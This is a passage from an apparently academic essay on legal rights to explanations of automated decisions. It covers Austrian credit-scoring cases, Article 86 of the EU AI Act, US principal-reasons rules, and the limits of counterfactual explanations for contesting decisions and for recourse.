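Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies about the new interpretation. The ruling sent CK's case back to the Vienna court, more than five years after the decision she was trying to enforce.

Other people soon benefited from it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports a judgment of 28 May 2025 on a complaint from December 2018. An unnamed credit agency had said that it made no automated decisions and held no specific scores for the complainant, but the court proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018.

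The agency cited trade secrets but did not identify them or submit the information to the court, despite repeated requests. Following the Court of Justice's approach to secrecy, the Federal Administrative Court therefore rejected the secrecy claim. It gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied.

In another case, the refusal came five minutes after the application. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, someone applied online for an energy contract at 13:25 on 17 October 2023. The supplier sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal at 13:30, citing insufficient creditworthiness. The credit score came from the agency KSV1870.

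In September 2025 the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) found that KSV1870 had violated the applicant's rights to information, to access and not to be subject to an automated decision. The campaign group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint, reports that the authority prohibited KSV1870 from running such checks on the applicant without consent. Both companies also had to provide a comprehensible explanation.

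In a judgment of 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. A bad score could have led the company to automatically refuse him payment by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because companies rely on such scores when deciding how to treat customers.

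The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that the mail-order company made a decision about the man, or how it affected him. A company's possible use of a score is not enough to require an explanation.

This follows from the connection between Articles 15 and 22, but it means that someone worried about their score cannot use this right to learn how the agency calculates it before they apply for anything. A customer who never sees an option to pay by invoice may also not know there was a decision to ask about.

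In a separate judgment on the same day, the court considered whether the economic statistics an agency uses in its scores are a consumer's personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* explains that a consumer had argued they were, because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court disagreed because the same figures may apply to many people. It did not decide whether the agency would have to disclose the statistics when explaining an automated decision.

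An explanation like the one in paragraph 62 could partly avoid that problem. If an agency used each district's average default rate, it could tell someone that a different address would have changed the result. The person would learn that their address had counted against them, and the agency would not have to release its statistics.

### Decisions in which a human takes part

The GDPR right does not cover many of the decisions that concern Busuioc, because Article 22 does not apply when an official seriously considers a model's advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a separate right for such cases. A person can ask for an explanation if an organisation based a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, even if the system did not make the decision by itself.

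The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including credit scoring, recruitment, access to public benefits and certain uses in law enforcement and the courts. It excludes systems used to manage critical infrastructure. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

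The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Busuioc wants from an account of a mixed decision. A caseworker who relied on a risk score would have to say what part the score played and what else supported the decision.

Article 86 does not require that caseworkers be able to understand the model, so an agency might accurately describe the role a score played but be unable to explain why the score was high. In SCHUFA, the court placed the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score, while Article 86 places it on the organisation that used the score. Unless that organisation gets information from its supplier, its explanation may lack detail.

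Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR. Górski also points to the EU's consumer credit directive, which uses similar language about explanations. He considers the GDPR an important guide to what that directive requires, though not everyone agrees.

### Whether people can use Article 86 yet

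The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was due to apply from that date. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems. It delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The amendment does not change the wording or date of Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

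Formally, then, the right has applied since August 2026. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also reads the postponement as limited to Chapter III. But anyone who tried to exercise the right today would face serious objections.

Legislators postponed the rule in the EU AI Act that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under that rule until December 2027. The affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

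Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is in use before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers the organisations that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The only general exception is for the Act's list of prohibited practices. For Annex III systems, the relevant date is most naturally 2 December 2027, so any system in use today predates it. A lender using such a system could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 yet, and that it never will if it keeps the same model.

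An applicant could point to the recitals, which attribute the delay to a shortage of technical standards and national authorities. A lender does not need a technical standard to explain why it refused a loan. But this argument would set recitals against the wording of a binding article, the same weakness that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi identified in the argument from Recital 71. Before the amendment, the European Commission (2025) also told organisations that the Act does not automatically apply to systems already on the market.

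Article 86 is in force, but few people are likely to be able to rely on it before December 2027. Even then, it may cover only new or redesigned systems for some time. Organisations that supply or use high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

People may also not know that AI was used in a decision about them, and so not think to ask about it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* notes that Article 26(11) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about someone to tell that person. That duty is in one of the postponed sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

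### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the amendment to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a larger package that would also amend the GDPR. The Commission wants to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. It also proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs to make for a contract, even if a human could have made it instead.

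Neither change would directly remove the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice found in Article 15. A clearer permission to automate could even extend that right to more decisions, although people would find it harder to object to the automation itself.

The European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR proposals when the AI Act amendment entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) had predicted that negotiations over the package would take at least two to three years, because the Commission's proposal went well beyond technical adjustments.

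### Principal reasons in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR right, but it has long required lenders to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that denies a consumer's application for credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision, so applicants do not have to prove that a refusal was fully automated.

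The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons in different ways. One is to compare the points an applicant received for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass the earlier lender's test on average have an income of £40,000, debts of £2,000 and four years at their address. The refused applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £4,000 and two years at their address. Under the lender's formula, the applicant scores 0.4 points lower than this group on income, 0.2 lower on debt and 0.1 lower on years at the address.

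The lender would list income first, then debt, then length of residence. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, and lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. An American lender could therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that two years was too short.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in a circular that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty. In a 2023 circular it added that a lender may not pick the closest reason from the regulation's sample form if that was not the real reason. Both circulars interpret existing law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

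A notice of principal reasons and a counterfactual can give the same applicant different information. The notice would list all three factors without amounts, while the closest counterfactual would include only income and show that £45,000 would have been enough.

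## Whether a counterfactual lets people contest a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected counterfactuals to give people grounds for contesting decisions. Whether they do depends on what is wrong with the decision. A lender, for example, may have used wrong data about an applicant or illegally counted something against them. Its rule may also be lawful but unreasonable, or it may work well for most people but lead to a faulty inference about this applicant.

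Whether a counterfactual lets people contest a decision also depends on how much the applicant has to show. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision-maker revoke a decision. The standard could require enough information to overturn the decision, or only enough to trigger a review. They adopt the weaker standard, which an applicant meets by showing a serious possibility of error. They also point out that contesting a decision is adversarial. A lender has little reason to mislead someone who wants advice on getting a loan next year, but it may prefer that an applicant who suspects a mistake never finds it.

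### Wrong data

An applicant who earns £50,000 can object to a letter that gives their income as £30,000, but a counterfactual exposes a wrong figure only if it mentions that figure. Suppose the applicant in the earlier loan example has lived at the same address for 22 years, but a clerk typed 2. With the right figure, the score would be 1.9, above the pass mark of 1.5. The search starts from the recorded data, so the closest counterfactual is still an income of £45,000. The applicant would see that the lender had recorded their income correctly and would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

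In the experiment by Belton and colleagues, people who saw the full list of data were worse at noticing a wrong figure. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to ask people to confirm their records, but they are too optimistic in saying this would guarantee that any error came to light.

An applicant who finds a mistake also needs to know whether it affected the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. The applicant could enter 22 years and see the refusal become an approval. The lender could then defend the refusal only by disputing the correction or questioning its own model.

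### An unlawful factor

Huang and Grote also discuss a lawsuit involving Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and had applied for low-skilled service jobs. The suit alleged that the hiring algorithm used personality tests that were irrelevant to the work and led to people with certain mental health conditions being rejected.

The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. If that were false, it is hard to see how he could have had a case. If it were true, he would still have to show that his illness explained the result and was not relevant to the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to help show that his illness was not relevant. Another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such evidence.

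An explanation that changes only the applicant's race needs less support. But Wachter and colleagues note that a protected attribute's influence on a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the decision-maker may have a legitimate justification. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

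A counterfactual can leave out a factor entirely, as the loan example shows. Suppose the lender adds 0.3 to every score, then deducts 0.3 from anyone who lives in a listed district. If most people in those districts belong to one ethnic group, this could be indirect discrimination. The applicant lives in a listed district, so the two adjustments cancel out and the score is still 0.9. If the counterfactual holds the district fixed, the lender's letter again says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. A neighbour just outside the district, with the same income, debt and years at their address, scores 1.2 and needs only £37,500.

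The explanation the applicant received is true, but it would have been the same if the lender had never considered districts. Living on their side of the boundary raises the income they need by £7,500, but they could discover this only by comparing letters with the neighbour.

Allowing the search to change the district may not help. Moving the applicant out of the district would raise the score to 1.2, which still fails, so a counterfactual that includes the move would also need an income of £37,500. If the lender measures a change of district by dividing it by the standard deviation, the move counts as a distance of at least 2, because the standard deviation of a variable coded as 0 or 1 is never more than 0.5. The combined change therefore has a distance of at least 2.75, compared with 1.5 for income alone.

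Under this formula, no applicant's closest counterfactual would include a change of district. Making up the lost 0.3 through extra income adds only 0.75 to the distance, which is always less than moving would add. Even people whom the lender would have approved at any other address would be told only about their income.

### Who chooses the explanation

Most decisions have many true counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whose closest counterfactual is that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second explanation, even though the first involves a smaller change, because the choice of formula for measuring the size of a change is open to dispute.

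People often need different explanations to contest a decision than to do better next time. A search for useful advice normally rules out changes to race, gender and age, which an applicant would want to check for discrimination. Applicants may also need to check combinations of changes. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

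Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine what it means to let the decision-maker choose. They group counterfactuals with the principal reasons that American lenders must give, because both mention some inputs and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations depend on four assumptions that people easily overlook:

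- A change in an input corresponds to something a person can do.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to show how changes in different inputs compare.
- The explanation can ignore other parts of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each input in a consistent direction, and gives only a yes or a no.

Some of these assumptions matter mainly to people deciding what to change, but others affect anyone who wants to contest a decision. For example, two lenders with different training data could give different but true explanations for the same refusal. A model might also favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed longer. If the explanation mentioned only "length of employment", an applicant would not know whether they had stayed too long or not long enough.

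Lenders also set interest rates, so they have to decide which loan the explanation is about. A lender could tell someone how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning what a cheaper one would have required. Barocas and colleagues worry that the lender might choose the rate that makes it the most money. More broadly, they argue that partial explanations give decision-makers a new power, because they alone decide what to leave out.

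They also identify a bias that can arise without bad intentions. Counterfactuals usually cite the features that are easiest to change, so they can conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and people may think the result was within their control. A notice of principal reasons might reveal more. In the loan example, suppose a fifth of the people who only just pass live in listed districts. Those who only just pass then lose an average of 0.06 points for their district, while the applicant loses 0.3. The lender's formula has only four factors, so a notice with four reasons would include the district, though the lender would not have to disclose how much it counted.

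To address the problem of choice, Wachter and colleagues propose providing several varied counterfactuals. This would help Kenji if one of them happened to change his race, but a varied set may still omit the important factor. Russell's method would also miss the district. Its second explanation would still be no debt and six years at the address, at a distance of 3.3, because leaving the district and paying off £3,000 of debt would be at a distance of at least 3.5.

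Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision-makers to disclose how they generate explanations. An expert who knew the distance formula could work out that the district would never appear in an explanation, but few applicants could. Barocas and colleagues also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, which would oblige lenders to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests, much as lawyers must act for their clients. But a lawyer does not normally advise a client on how to complain about that lawyer, which is roughly what this duty would require of a lender.

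### Questions from the applicant

Another solution is to let affected people choose the counterfactuals. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that a question such as "What would happen if I were male?" can reveal discrimination even though the answer is useless as advice. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of such questions to the model. Behm could have asked about his test result and then his race, instead of learning that he would have got the job with a PhD.

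If the applicant in the listed district asked whether they would have got the loan at an address outside it, the answer would be no, because a score of 1.2 still fails. To see the district's effect, they would have to ask whether £37,500 would have been enough outside the district, and then whether it would have been enough inside. If the system returned scores as well as decisions, a single question would show that changing the address raises the score from 0.9 to 1.2. The what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues describe would reveal the model's estimates, so it would be much more useful here than yes-or-no answers alone.

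People also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all their own habits but not which one is relevant. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder, but may not have realised that it could affect a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help people choose their questions. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. Relying on case workers would also remove much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap explanation that software can send to everyone.

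Decision-makers also have reason to limit how many questions an applicant can ask, since the answers could reveal trade secrets or information about people in the training data. A low limit makes the applicant less likely to find the evidence they need.

### Comparing groups

Some discrimination is easier to find by comparing many people's explanations. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a measure called burden, which is the average distance between group members' actual data and their counterfactuals. If people in one group generally have to change more to get a loan, the lender may be treating that group unfairly.

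The result depends on who is included in the average. Suppose three people in a listed district would have scores of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 without any adjustment, and three people elsewhere would have the same scores. The lender refuses all three people in the listed district, who would need £15,000, £5,000 and £2,500 more income to be approved. Elsewhere it refuses only the first person, who would need £7,500 more. The average for refused applicants is £7,500 in both places, so the burden looks equal. If the average also includes approved applicants, who need no extra income, it stays at £7,500 in the listed district but falls to £2,500 elsewhere.

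Another method, PreCoF, compares how often each attribute changes in different groups' counterfactuals. It treats counterfactuals that change only a sensitive attribute as a sign of explicit bias. To find implicit bias, according to *FACEGroup* (2024), it trains the model without sensitive attributes and looks for other features that affect the groups differently. Neither comparison would reveal much in the loan example if every closest counterfactual changed only income. A regulator would do better to change only each person's district, which would reverse two of the three refusals in the listed district.

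*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) addresses models that do not use a sensitive attribute such as gender. It generates several counterfactuals for a rejected person and counts how many seem to belong to a different demographic group. If most of the counterfactuals that would get a rejected woman accepted seem to describe men, the model may be relying on features that stand in for gender.

People can misread group comparisons too. In a small user study, *GLOBE-CE* (2023) used a model that was biased against women, but the changes needed to reverse a refusal were biased against men. Seven of eight people who saw explanations from an older method, AReS, said the required changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. People who saw GLOBE-CE's explanations described it correctly more often.

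An individual applicant rarely has the data for such comparisons, so a regulator or auditor would have to make them. The results may not settle the applicant's own case. Huang and Grote point out that a model can treat groups similarly overall and still discriminate against one person, or harm a group without harming every member.

### A rule without a justification

Even if the lender's data are correct and its factors are lawful, an applicant might object that £45,000 is an unreasonable income to require. A counterfactual gives the threshold but not the reason for it. Wachter and colleagues say that people do not need to know why income counts to contest a decision based on it. This is true if the lender has recorded the wrong income, but not if the applicant disputes how much weight income should have.

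In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that an accountable bank must justify its system to its customers. The bank might explain where its data came from, defend its modelling assumptions and error rates, and argue that its thresholds are reasonable.

But the bank and the customer may judge this justification by different standards. The bank might point to the past success of its methods, while the customer might distrust machine learning altogether. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's always do, anyone could reject even an accurate and ethically responsible system.

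Binns looks for a solution in public reason, an idea in political philosophy associated with John Rawls and others. It holds that rules imposed on everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or personal moral views. Equality of opportunity might be a principle they could all accept. Public reason also limits which complaints are reasonable. If a landlord's scoring system stopped favouring members of one religion, those members could not reasonably object to losing that advantage.

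In the loan example, public reason would require the lender to defend the district deduction, perhaps by saying that people in those districts default more often. Binns discusses a similar dispute about gender and driving, where being a woman may correlate with driving responsibly without causing it. Reasonable people disagree about whether such a correlation justifies treating someone differently. Binns suggests that if a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification may fail by default.

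Binns deliberately leaves open what the shared principles are, so two people who accept public reason could still disagree about the deduction. Another objection is that democratic laws already impose the public's standards on lenders. Binns replies that legislators cannot anticipate how every system will develop, and that making a company explain itself can expose violations. Making the company explain itself would help the applicant in the listed district considerably more than a counterfactual. The sentence about £45,000 identifies one rule they could question, but they cannot question the district deduction if they do not know it exists.

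### An inference that fails for one person

A model can be accurate overall, use only permissible factors and still be wrong about someone. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that in his case causes too much iron. The explanation helps him see why the model's reasoning does not apply to him, if he knows about diet, iron and his condition.

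Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. They ask what a counterfactual proves when it conflicts with the common intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. For example, the lender would refuse the applicant at an income of £44,900 but approve them at £45,000. If both cases deserve the same treatment, one decision must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The intuition can also be mistaken, since a lender has a good reason to distinguish between a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old. They conclude that such a conflict can reveal an error in the decision about the applicant or someone very similar, but that this isn't enough to overturn the refusal.

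This conclusion is less damaging under Huang and Grote's weaker standard, because an error in a similar case might justify a review. But any lender with a cut-off treats some very similar people differently, so a reviewer would probably want more evidence than a difference in treatment.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose drawing one kind of evidence from the many models that a lender could have built equally well. Developers make some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, and different choices can produce different decisions about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

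That figure describes the risk in picking a model. It would be the same if the refusal were correct, so it does not show that the refusal was wrong. Still, if an applicant learned that an arbitrary choice might have decided the result, they would have a good argument for asking a person to look at the case.

They also want people to be able to submit evidence that the model did not use. A student whom a school's software flags for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might produce records of ten years of rent payments. The lender's model cannot assess evidence it was not built to use, so the applicant would have to persuade an employee that the payments matter.

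### What happens after a challenge

There is little evidence about how well counterfactuals work in real disputes. Huang and Grote rely on invented cases and Behm's lawsuit, while Freiesleben and colleagues rely mainly on definitions and proofs. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do with counterfactual explanations. The Austrian dispute over CK's phone contract was a real challenge, but a contradiction between two of the credit agency's results pointed to the problem, not a counterfactual.

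The value of an explanation also depends on who reconsiders the decision. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities under the GDPR. A person could decide again without the model, or consider both the model's assessment and the applicant's objections. A person could also check the data and let the model decide again, or the model could decide again with no human involvement. If a person ignores the model, an explanation of the first decision won't affect the new one. If the lender only corrects the data and runs the model again, an applicant whose 22 years at an address had been recorded as 2 would get the loan, but an applicant who objected to the district deduction would get the same score as before.

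## Whether following a counterfactual changes the next decision

An applicant whom the lender refused correctly under its own rules has little to contest, but may still want a loan later. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's third aim for counterfactuals was to help such people. The applicant in the earlier example knows that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. But income is only an input to the model. To change it, the applicant has to take a step such as asking for a raise or finding another job, and then apply again to a lender that may have changed its model in the meantime.

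### What a person can change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. People can usually change their income and debt but not their age, and a lender should not expect anyone to change their marital status. Some inputs can change in only one direction, as when a person gains a doctorate.

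Ustun and colleagues' method searches for the smallest permitted change that reverses the decision. It measures the size of a change by how many percentiles a person would have to move. If £30,000 is at the 40th percentile of incomes and £45,000 is at the 70th, raising income from the first to the second is a change of 0.30. If a person has to change several inputs, the method counts only the largest shift. For advice to individuals, they suggest a different formula, which treats moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile as more than six times as large a change as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

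Some people have no feasible route to approval. Suppose the applicant could never earn more than £32,000. Even with no debt, they would score only 1.38, and they would need almost two and a half more years at the same address to reach 1.5. For a linear model like this one, Ustun and colleagues' software can prove that no permitted change would lead to approval. It cannot prove this for a neural network, the kind of model Wachter and colleagues most wanted to explain. The result also depends on the limits someone sets on the permitted changes. If the software allowed any income, it would report that everyone has recourse, including people who would need to earn a million pounds.

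An interpretable model does not guarantee recourse either. If a lender published a simple formula that counts whether someone has ever defaulted, people with an old default might understand exactly why they can never get a loan. Ustun and colleagues found this problem in models trained on credit card data from 30,000 people. As they pushed the models to use fewer inputs, accuracy changed little, but more people lost any route to approval. For those who still had one, the median cost, a measure of difficulty, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The cause was an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted. A lender could solve the problem by recording only recent defaults.

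Recourse can also be much harder for groups missing from the training data. In another test, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on applicants of all ages and another without anyone under 35, and set both to approve the same share of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A young adult given a counterfactual by the second model would have no way of knowing that including people their age in the training data would have made approval much easier.

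### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays £45,000 and moves to another city to take it, so their years at the current address fall from 2 to 0. Their score is now 1.8 − 0.4 + 0 = 1.4, and the lender refuses them again. The original explanation was true, because it described what would have happened if only income had been different, but the applicant could not take this job without moving.

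Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that this is a general problem with using counterfactuals as advice. Acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the inputs a person changes do not affect any others. If they do, the advice may fail or require more change than necessary.

In one example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant would pass.

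To find this answer, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes, plus a term for anything else particular to the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Find the personal term.** Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 of the applicant's balance must have some other source.
2. **Make the change.** Set the salary to $85,000.
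3. **Recalculate everything that depends on it.** The new balance is $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000.

With a structural causal model, the applicant could also have foreseen the effect of moving, but only if the model included the job itself. The new job causes both the higher income and the move, and the lender's formula has no input for it. The third step would then have set years at the address to 0 and given a score of 1.4 before the applicant accepted the offer. They would have learned that they needed £47,500 in the new city, or £45,000 from an employer near home. Barocas and colleagues had pointed out a similar problem, that a better-paid job can reset a person's length of employment. Changing jobs is one of the most obvious ways to earn more, but Karimi and colleagues leave actions that change several inputs at once for future work.

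Karimi and colleagues estimate that causal advice could save people a good deal of effort. For 50 people whom models trained on German credit data had classified as risky, ordinary counterfactuals required more effort than causal advice, on average 39 per cent more with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. But these savings are real only if the causal equations are right, and the researchers had to choose which variables affect which and then estimate the equations by fitting straight lines to the data.

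It is hard to know whether a causal model is correct. A lender's records may show that people with higher salaries have larger balances, but this could be because they save more, because their families are rich, or both. The effect of a raise depends on which explanation is right. Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known. They reply that ordinary counterfactuals also rely on a causal assumption when people use them as advice: either that inputs do not affect one another or that people can hold the rest fixed without extra effort. This is a good reply, since a rough causal model might still be better than one that is plainly wrong. But a lender that relied on a rough model would have to admit that its advice might fail.

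Wachter and colleagues concede that unexpected connections between inputs can make counterfactuals less useful as guides to the future. They suggest changing several inputs together, such as income and career, to describe a more realistic situation. Their main reason for doing without a causal model is that counterfactuals can help find errors in the data, and Karimi and colleagues agree that they are promising for that. The two groups disagree mainly about advice, and there the objection is persuasive, because a lender that sends the sentence about £45,000 should expect people to act on it.

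### When the lender changes its model

Even an applicant who gets a raise without moving may be rejected again. Suppose their income rises to £45,000 and nothing else about them changes, but the lender has raised the pass mark from 1.5 to 1.6. They now score 1.5, as the explanation implied, but are rejected because that score is below the new pass mark.

Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so someone who follows a counterfactual may be assessed by a different model from the one that rejected them. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested this using data on credit, education and criminal justice. They trained a model, generated recommendations for the people it rejected, and then trained a second model in the same way on data from a later period, a different place, or a corrected version of the original records. They then checked whether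 the second model would accept people who had followed the recommendations exactly. All three kinds of change could invalidate recommendations, including those from methods that use causal models.

Rawal and colleagues also show that, on average, recommendations that demand less of people are more likely to fail. Cheap recommendations tend to leave people only just past the threshold. For a linear model, if the threshold moves against applicants by a distance δ, they calculate that the share of recommendations that fail is:

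1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average margin by which the recommendations clear the old threshold. If the threshold rises by half the average margin, 39 per cent of them fail, and if it rises by the full average margin, 63 per cent fail. These figures assume that the margins follow an exponential distribution, in which small margins are more common than large ones. The closest counterfactual has no margin, so any rise in the threshold makes it fail.

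One remedy is to recommend that the applicant make a larger change. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, propose a method called ROAR, which searches for a recommendation that would still work after the worst of a range of possible changes to the model. The table shows how much the applicant would have to earn to be safe from different model changes.

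| Change after the refusal | Score with an income of £45,000 | Income needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | £45,000 |
| Pass mark rises to 1.6 | 1.5 | £47,500 |
| Weight on income falls from 0.04 to 0.036 | 1.32 | £50,000 |
| Applicant moves house | 1.4 | £47,500 |
| All three | 1.22 | About £55,600 |

The applicant would need a raise of £25,600 instead of £15,000 to guard against everything in the table. If the lender then changed nothing, most of the extra effort would have been unnecessary.

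Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on lending and education data, using the same three kinds of change as Rawal and colleagues. They report that its recommendations remained valid much more often than those of earlier methods, without requiring substantially more effort to follow. They also prove an upper limit on the extra effort. This limit depends on how large a change in the model the method allows for, which someone has to choose in advance. ROAR uses a linear approximation of complex models, so its protection may be weaker for a neural network.

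Advice can fail for other reasons too. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) separates changes in the model from small deviations in how people carry out a recommendation. An applicant who reaches £44,900 has done almost everything the lender described but would still fail. Ustun and colleagues add that people may unknowingly change an input that the explanation left out, as the applicant did by moving. They suggest adding a margin for such changes or listing the other inputs that must stay the same.

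Recommendations can even stop working because people follow them. If many applicants follow a lender's advice, their records enter the data used to train the next model, which may then score people like them differently. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works after such an update, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it. A margin chosen to cover small random changes may not be enough here, because the advice itself causes the model to change.

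### Better prospects or only a better score

Whether a model reacts in this way depends partly on whether the advice makes people more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. This doesn't improve their finances, so the score predicts repayment less accurately. When the lender retrains the model, extra accounts may stop raising scores, and the next person to follow the old advice would gain nothing.

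Someone can follow such advice in good faith, though people often call this gaming. Ustun and colleagues listed changes that would have led one of their models to approve a 28-year-old. One was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. Nobody would choose this as a way to become a better borrower. Like Freiesleben's example of the applicant with two more pets, it is more useful as evidence that the model is strange than as advice.

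Improvement-focused recourse, which König and colleagues proposed in 2023, recommends only changes that should improve the outcome the model is meant to predict. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) repeats their example of a model that uses symptoms to predict whether someone has Covid. Taking cough drops could change the prediction without changing whether the person is infected. In the loan example, paying off debt probably makes someone more likely to repay. Staying at the same address might not, even if people who stay put tend to repay. To give improvement-focused advice, the lender would need to know what causes people to repay, as well as how the model's inputs affect one another.

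Avasarala and colleagues study how a lender could choose its model and its advice together. The lender recommends the action that raises a person's score the most after subtracting a penalty for effort. People follow the recommendation, which may change both their data and their real ability to repay, and the lender then retrains its model. The researchers look for a stable model, which retraining on the resulting data would leave unchanged, and prove that repeated retraining leads to one if people's responses are not too strong. On partly simulated data and real credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less incentive to manipulate inputs that do not affect repayment.

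A stable model would also protect people who follow its advice, because stability of this kind guarantees performative validity, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* notes. But the result depends on knowing the causal effects, a difficulty Karimi and colleagues also face. The solution is also rather crude as advice to individuals. Avasarala and colleagues assume that scores are linear and that the effort an action takes rises with the square of its size. Under these assumptions, the recommended action does not depend on the person's data, so the lender would advise someone with no debt to reduce it by the same amount as everyone else.

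Raising an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay sometimes helps the lender avoid a mistake, because some people whom lenders refuse would have repaid. But the lender cannot tell these people apart from others who follow the same advice.

### More approvals and more mistakes

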